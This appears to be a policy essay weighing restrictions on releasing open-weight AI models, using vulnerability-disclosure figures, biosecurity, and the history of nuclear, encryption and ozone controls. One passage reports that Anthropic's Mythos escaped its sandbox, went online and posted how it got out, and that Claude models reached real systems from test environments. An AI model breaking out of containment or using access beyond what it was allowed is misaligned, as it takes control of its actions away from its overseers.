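Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some repaired them quickly, including Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies outside the project patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which business customers could already buy.

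Repairs to open-source software, which often depend on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes its counts on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
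| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the reports are false alarms. But users still have to install a patch before it protects them.

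People are the bottleneck at each step. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

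Critics think the project achieved little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. It also reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches in May suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

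According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every patch the company knows about. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, which may be the project's main benefit. The figures do show that open-source maintainers could not keep up. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

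Unrepaired flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret. VulnCheck found that duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It will therefore disclose serious flaws reported from January 2027 after 30 days instead of 90. A longer delay before attackers get strong models would give maintainers more time, but paying more maintainers might help as much.

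It is also unclear how much harm the short head start prevented. By 6 October, more than five weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to an analysis by Nathan Lambert that appears in a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog. This is mildly reassuring, though attackers rarely say which tools they used, and five weeks is not long to prepare a major attack.

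### Biological defences

Biological defences tend to take longer than software fixes because they can't be downloaded like a patch. Toner, who claims no expertise in the field, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and investing in vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Governments could expand screening of DNA orders within months by making it compulsory, because many suppliers already check customers and orders voluntarily. AI may help, and *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) mentions models that learn to spot malicious DNA designs. But a buyer could turn to a foreign supplier that doesn't check, so one such supplier could defeat screening, much as one publisher can defeat a release restriction. Governments could also stockpile masks and gowns within a year or so if they ordered before an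 outbreak. In 2020 they all ordered at once, and shortages lasted for months.

Monitoring networks need laboratories and trained staff, and countries that have few of either would probably need years to build and train them. Vaccines are harder still to develop. The first widely used covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that speed depended on many years of earlier research. Researchers have spent decades seeking a universal flu vaccine, another item on Toner's list, and one or two more years might not produce it. That could be enough time, though, to build factories that make other vaccines faster.

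A delay of a year or two is therefore more useful for improving screening and stockpiles than for developing new kinds of medicine. Each month of delay may still be worth more than it would be in cybersecurity, because an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. But some of the time to prepare has already passed. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and noted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. A restriction adopted in 2027 would only extend that buffer.

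### Who would pay for the delay?

Some of the harm from a delay would fall on small security teams. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* points out that they did not include its rival OpenAI. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai had a product to promote, but Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already similarly complained that attackers could secretly run an open model nearly as capable as the best closed one, which most defenders could not use. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects and looser safeguards to vetted professionals. These measures reduce the problem, but the defenders still depend on one company's permission.

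Customers would have less choice. Several hosting companies can compete to run the same open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell access and on what terms. Outside researchers would also have to study the newest models through a service and could not examine the weights.

Poorer countries have fewer alternatives than rich ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. Instead, they adapt open models to local languages and laws. The essay opposes an American restriction because these users would switch to Chinese models. If the United States and China both restricted release, that objection would largely disappear for the United States, but a health ministry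 in Kenya would be worse off because it could no longer get an equivalent model from either country.

Officials would gain the power to decide who may use the strongest models. The legal publication Lawfare warns that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to produce dependable safety benefits. Published tests and a right of appeal would make the process less arbitrary, but some tests would probably have to stay secret. A government that withholds a hacking model from the public may also want to use it for its own operations.

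Enforcement could also become more intrusive over time. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although governments could control a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. A release restriction starts out much milder, since it applies to a few dozen developers and not to the people who download models. As training got cheaper, officials would have to monitor many more developers. A restriction that expired for each ability after a set time would avoid much of this added monitoring, and the deadline might encourage defenders to prepare.

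### Brooks's case for open models at the frontier

The technology policy researcher Ben Brooks makes a broader case against restriction in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks saw American companies making a habit of publishing only models already behind the best closed ones. Brooks argues that if frontier AI becomes essential, workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent it from a handful of firms, an arrangement the article calls "digital feudalism". They won't be able to inspect the model for hidden faults, adapt it freely or keep their data from its owner.

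Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default, and to restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The evidence for a restriction should also meet a minimum level of confidence. Brooks points out that people other than developers can also prevent harm. Security companies can repair software, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys it.

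A narrow restriction would leave most models unrestricted, as its supporters can point out, because very few of the many thousands online come near the level that worries governments. But those few are the ones people most want. Brooks adds that exempting cheap or small models creates a "regulatory cliff", beyond which developers face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply.

Hacking ability is hard to separate from programming ability, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can usually find ways to attack it too. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced its hacking score by less than ten points. A restriction on hacking ability could therefore also keep the best programming models from being published. Biological abilities may be easier to separate, since few businesses need a model that can help design a pathogen.

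Governments could keep the restriction narrow by raising the danger threshold as defences improved. Once companies had fixed the most important software and could patch new flaws quickly, there would be much less reason to withhold models at the level of Mythos Preview.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. That claim was easier to defend before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the model would probably have created a new situation for attackers and defenders if it had been widely available. Brooks's standard might now justify restricting a model that tests show can build serious attacks, but it would hardly justify restricting one merely because it has more than 2 trillion weights.

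Brooks would also accept a requirement that outsiders test a model before release, that the results be shared with bodies such as CAISI, and that the developer justify in writing its decision to publish. This would give defenders a warning, but the developer could still release the model if it disagreed with the testers.

### What a restriction would miss

People already have the weights of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, and no new rule can take them back. So the adaptation buffer for hacking at roughly GLM-5.3's level has ended, and a restriction could delay only the spread of stronger abilities.

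Models can also become more dangerous after they are published. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which could leave defenders almost no buffer.

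A release restriction also does nothing about harm from models that developers keep and use themselves. Several incidents involving Anthropic's models did not require anyone to publish weights. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos had escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it got out. In July, according to its *Security* page, Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which models reached the internet, all built by the same outside partner.

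According to Lawfare, some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally, which rules on deployment don't address. Toner also doesn't extend the argument for adaptation to the possibility of AI escaping human control. Societies have long dealt with criminals who use new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

A restriction might even increase the internal risk slightly if developers used strong models privately for longer while outsiders could not examine them. Governments would need separate rules for such models on testing, security and incident reporting. They could not enforce those rules by watching for public uploads, so inspectors would need access to the developers' computers and records.

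## How have small groups of supplier states fared with other technologies?

Governments have tried to control other technologies through the few states that supply them. Nuclear exporters slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. American controls on encryption software lasted for decades, then collapsed within a few years. The Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with a limited membership and now includes every state.

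### Nuclear exports

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was already in force, but its export clause covered materials and equipment, not know-how. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty, and American officials worried that French companies would sell whatever others withheld.

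US secretary of state Henry Kissinger chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers over a large public conference. Seven governments founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*, a collection of declassified papers: Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that these were nearly all the capable suppliers of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union thus cooperated on a shared danger despite the Cold War, much as the United States and China would have to on AI.

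France was the hardest to recruit, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials feared being seen as members of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The other members also had to accept rules no stricter than France would tolerate. Canada wanted importers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, but France refused, and the group didn't adopt that rule until the 1990s. France is again the most capable outsider in AI, and might demand a weaker rule as a condition of joining, as it did then.

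The 1975 guidelines listed goods that a member should export only under international inspection. They also urged restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two ways to make bomb material. They had no legal force, so each government applied them through its own laws. Seven more states joined in 1976. Two years later the group stopped meeting because of internal disagreements, and it resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. It now has 48 participating governments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

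It is hard to say how much the Nuclear Suppliers Group slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons since 1975, but alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and domestic politics help to explain why others didn't. In 1978 France withdrew from a contract to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan, which made one route to a bomb much harder. But India and Pakistan continued their programmes, partly through trade that defied the group's guidelines, and both tested weapons in 1998, as the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* recounts. George Vest, an American official who helped to set up the group, had warned from the start that the guidelines could not prevent "indigenous" development. Restricting the release of AI models likewise cannot stop an outsider that is able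 to train an equivalent model itself.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan exposed a different weakness, which was that the group's list left out dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Khan had worked in the Netherlands and took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but Pakistan still needed parts. According to the Wilson Center, British officials discovered in 1978 and 1979 that Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, which supply centrifuges with electricity at the right frequency but also have ordinary industrial uses.

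The network later became a supplier itself, selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had parts made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the suppliers' group. Western governments intercepted a shipment bound for Libya in 2003. Investigators later found an electronic copy of a bomb design on network members' computers.

Khan's designs were as easy to copy as a model's weights, but a nuclear programme needs much more than designs. Libya had bought plans and many components, and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. One person in the AI industry who passed on weights could therefore do much more damage to a release restriction than Khan did to nuclear controls.

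### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a separate licence for each export. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign communications.

In 1992 officials agreed to ease exports of products with encryption keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but customers soon wanted 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities.

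By then a strong alternative was available for free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that appeared online in 1991. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) write in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that PGP reached foreign users even though people had uploaded it only to American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government didn't challenge the publication.

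Other programmers challenged the rules in court. In 1994 Phil Karn asked the State Department for permission to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same code. Officials allowed the book but not the disk, and a judge dismissed Karn's challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, argued that requiring a licence to publish code online violated free speech, and he won in a district court and again on appeal. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

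An American developer who wanted to publish weights could cite Bernstein's victories, but they leave the law unsettled.

Foreign competition hurt the controls at least as much as the lawsuits did. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found 17 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry campaign, helped pay for the work, but the report lists the products, so the count can be checked. It also quotes a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers and won half of the European internet banking market. If the United States and China restricted the release of model weights, Mistral could profit in the same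 way.

The United States loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. It moved most encryption products from the munitions list to ordinary commercial controls in 1996, allowed exports with 56-bit keys in 1998, and stopped restricting nearly all retail products in January 2000. After that, anyone posting free encryption source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department.

Even so, Diffie and Landau (2005) judge in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the controls worked for forty of their fifty years. This is a notable concession, because both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports. The controls also reduced the use of strong encryption inside the United States, because companies disliked making one version for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners.

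That success is less encouraging for AI than it sounds. Partial compliance helped intelligence agencies as long as most messages stayed easy to read, even if a few careful people used PGP. It helps much less once a dangerous model is published, because the people a restriction is meant to stop are the most likely to look for a copy.

### The Wassenaar exemption

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Western export-control committee after the Cold War. Its member states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. In 1998 its 33 members agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. American officials expected members to control anything stronger, but the arrangement left the decision to each government.

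A much larger gap was the Wassenaar Arrangement's exemption for software "in the public domain", which its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines as software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exemption for software sold in shops explicitly excludes encryption, but the public-domain exemption does not. So a member might require a licence for a boxed encryption program while letting its author post the same program online for free. According to Privacy International's *Open-source software*, the reason is that governments consider whether they can effectively control an item before they list it, and they can hardly control free software.

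The same exemption would cover most open weights, whether lawyers classed them as software or as technology. A model whose licence forbids redistribution might not qualify, though ordinary copyright restrictions don't disqualify a model. The members could rewrite the exemption so that controls applied to a first publication, but only by consensus. Russia has vetoed several additions to the list, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, and China isn't a member. A joint restriction on releasing weights would need a new agreement.

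### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They do the same damage wherever anyone releases them, so a country that ignored a ban could undo the ban's benefits for other countries.

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals when negotiators completed it in September 1987. It could take effect once eleven states had ratified it, if together they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It took effect on 1 January 1989, covering most consumption even though most states had not yet joined. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold based on developers, though it would have to cover all the capable ones.

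The treaty then penalized states that stayed out. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members and later stopped exporting to them. They also drew up a list of products containing CFCs and banned imports of those from non-members, as Brack describes. A state that had not joined could avoid the penalties by submitting data showing that it followed the limits anyway. Some negotiators later recalled that the main aim was to recruit members, while others said it was to stop factories from moving abroad, which is the CFC industry's version of the safe-haven problem.

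Members of the Montreal Protocol offered rewards as well as threats. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help them pay for compliance. China and India joined soon afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to this help, along with clear scientific evidence and available substitutes. According to the WTO, the treaty reached universal ratification in 2009, 22 years after negotiations ended.

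There is no obvious AI equivalent of the ban on refrigerators. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't reliably tell whether a program was written with a forbidden model. Members of the ozone treaty had a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing any. In 1993 they concluded that a ban on such goods wasn't feasible, in a decision listed in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*. AI trade measures would therefore have to target something else, such as chips or paid access to the strongest closed models.

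Chinese developers would also have a harder time replacing open weights than chemical companies had replacing CFCs. The chemical companies could keep their customers by selling them new products, but Chinese developers are short of the chips needed to run their models as an online service.

### Four points of comparison

| | Nuclear technology | Encryption software | CFCs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
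| Physical or copyable? | Mostly physical, with copyable designs | Copyable | Physical | Copyable |
| Suppliers | Seven founding states | At least 35 countries besides the US by 1999 | A limited number of chemical producers | Mainly two states at the frontier, with France behind them |
| Cost of entry | Very high, and takes years | One skilled programmer's time | A chemical plant | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but falling |
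| How others detect a breach | Inspections, customs and spying, often late | Public posts are visible; private copies are not | Trade records and air samples | Public uploads are visible at once; private transfers are not |

Among these technologies, encryption is the most similar to AI models in how easily it can be copied. A single upload of PGP was enough to make it available worldwide, and nobody could withdraw it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" and recommends regulating hardware instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) models chip controls on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because algorithms and data are harder to control.

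Of the three technologies, encryption is the least like AI in its cost of entry. Zimmermann could write PGP alone, and hundreds of foreign companies could make or sell comparable products. American controls failed largely because the rest of the world could do without American encryption. Very few organisations that want a frontier model can yet do without American or Chinese developers.

That difference will shrink. At the central estimate used earlier, the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a $500 million model would cost $50,000 to match after about six and a half years. A small company could then afford it, and restricting that level of ability would be nearly as hopeless as restricting PGP.

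McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that states can monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, bulky or expensive, whereas the barriers to training advanced AI are changing rapidly. They also expect authoritarian governments to cheat, so they want the United States to refuse binding limits. Their argument about barriers is strong against a permanent restriction but much weaker against one meant to last a year or two. As for cheating, the Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a public model upload is easier to notice than a secret centrifuge plant.

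The ozone case is the least useful guide to detecting violations. In 2018 scientists reported that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and others later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. A delay of several years was tolerable because the ozone damage built up gradually, but there would be no such time to respond after a dangerous model was published.

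### What wide membership adds

A supplier group can control what its members sell or publish, but it cannot place duties on companies and users in other countries, and those duties matter as soon as a dangerous file gets out. The United Nations Security Council addressed this gap in 2004, a few months after Khan's network was exposed, with Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to maintain export controls and to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) reports that many states outside the group now follow its guidelines partly to meet the export control requirement. The EU helps other countries build the necessary systems, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

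A wide AI agreement could similarly require every state to make hosting companies delete prohibited weights and refuse to run them.

Police also need help from other states. If somebody in a country outside the agreement uses a leaked model to attack a hospital abroad, investigators may need server records, a search and an arrest in the attacker's country, none of which the United States or China can order. Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004 and did not let foreign investigators question him directly. A treaty can commit governments to share evidence and to prosecute or extradite suspects, though a government that wants to protect someone may still refuse.

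Wide membership also makes rules more legitimate. In 1978 the nuclear suppliers published their guidelines partly to dispel suspicions of a "secret cartel", but importing states still had no vote, and the complaint has persisted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests combining global representation with permanent seats or extra voting power for the leading AI states. States such as Brazil would then have a say in which models count as too dangerous, while the states that have to enforce the limit would keep more influence over it.

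States that give something up want something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, from power stations to medical isotopes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts the number of member states at 191. The ozone fund offered states money in a similar bargain. An AI treaty could guarantee access to withheld models through a service, as Belfield's proposed agency might, and pay for help in repairing software. Two supplier states could offer the same things without a treaty, but they could withdraw them at will.

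Large groups have these advantages, but they act more slowly. The EEAS reports that in 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a public statement and deadlocked over its next chair. A similar group for missile technology held no plenary meeting that year. According to SIPRI, after Russia vetoed controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a growing number of states and the EU adopted them on their own. A danger threshold for AI may need changing several times a year, so it would be unwise to require dozens of governments to approve each change.

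### Substitutes or first stages?

The ozone treaty is the clearest example of starting with a small agreement. Its founders acted before most states had joined, but they wrote the trade rules to account for non-members and soon paid poorer countries to take part.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was already in force. Its members filled a gap in the treaty by agreeing on export rules faster than the full membership could have. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 later made some of their voluntary practices binding on all states. The group has lasted half a century, but always alongside a treaty that gave most countries a reason not to build nuclear weapons.

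Encryption controls came closest to replacing a wide agreement. They worked while few companies outside the United States and its allies made good encryption and few civilians wanted it. Once both changed, the United States had no broad agreement to rely on, and other governments had little reason to help.

A restriction on releasing model weights could begin as the encryption controls did, with a few supplier states and no general treaty. But it took 22 years for every state to join the ozone treaty, and a well-funded outsider may need less than two years to match a withheld model. The founding states would have to start recruiting others as soon as the restriction began, and offer them something for joining.
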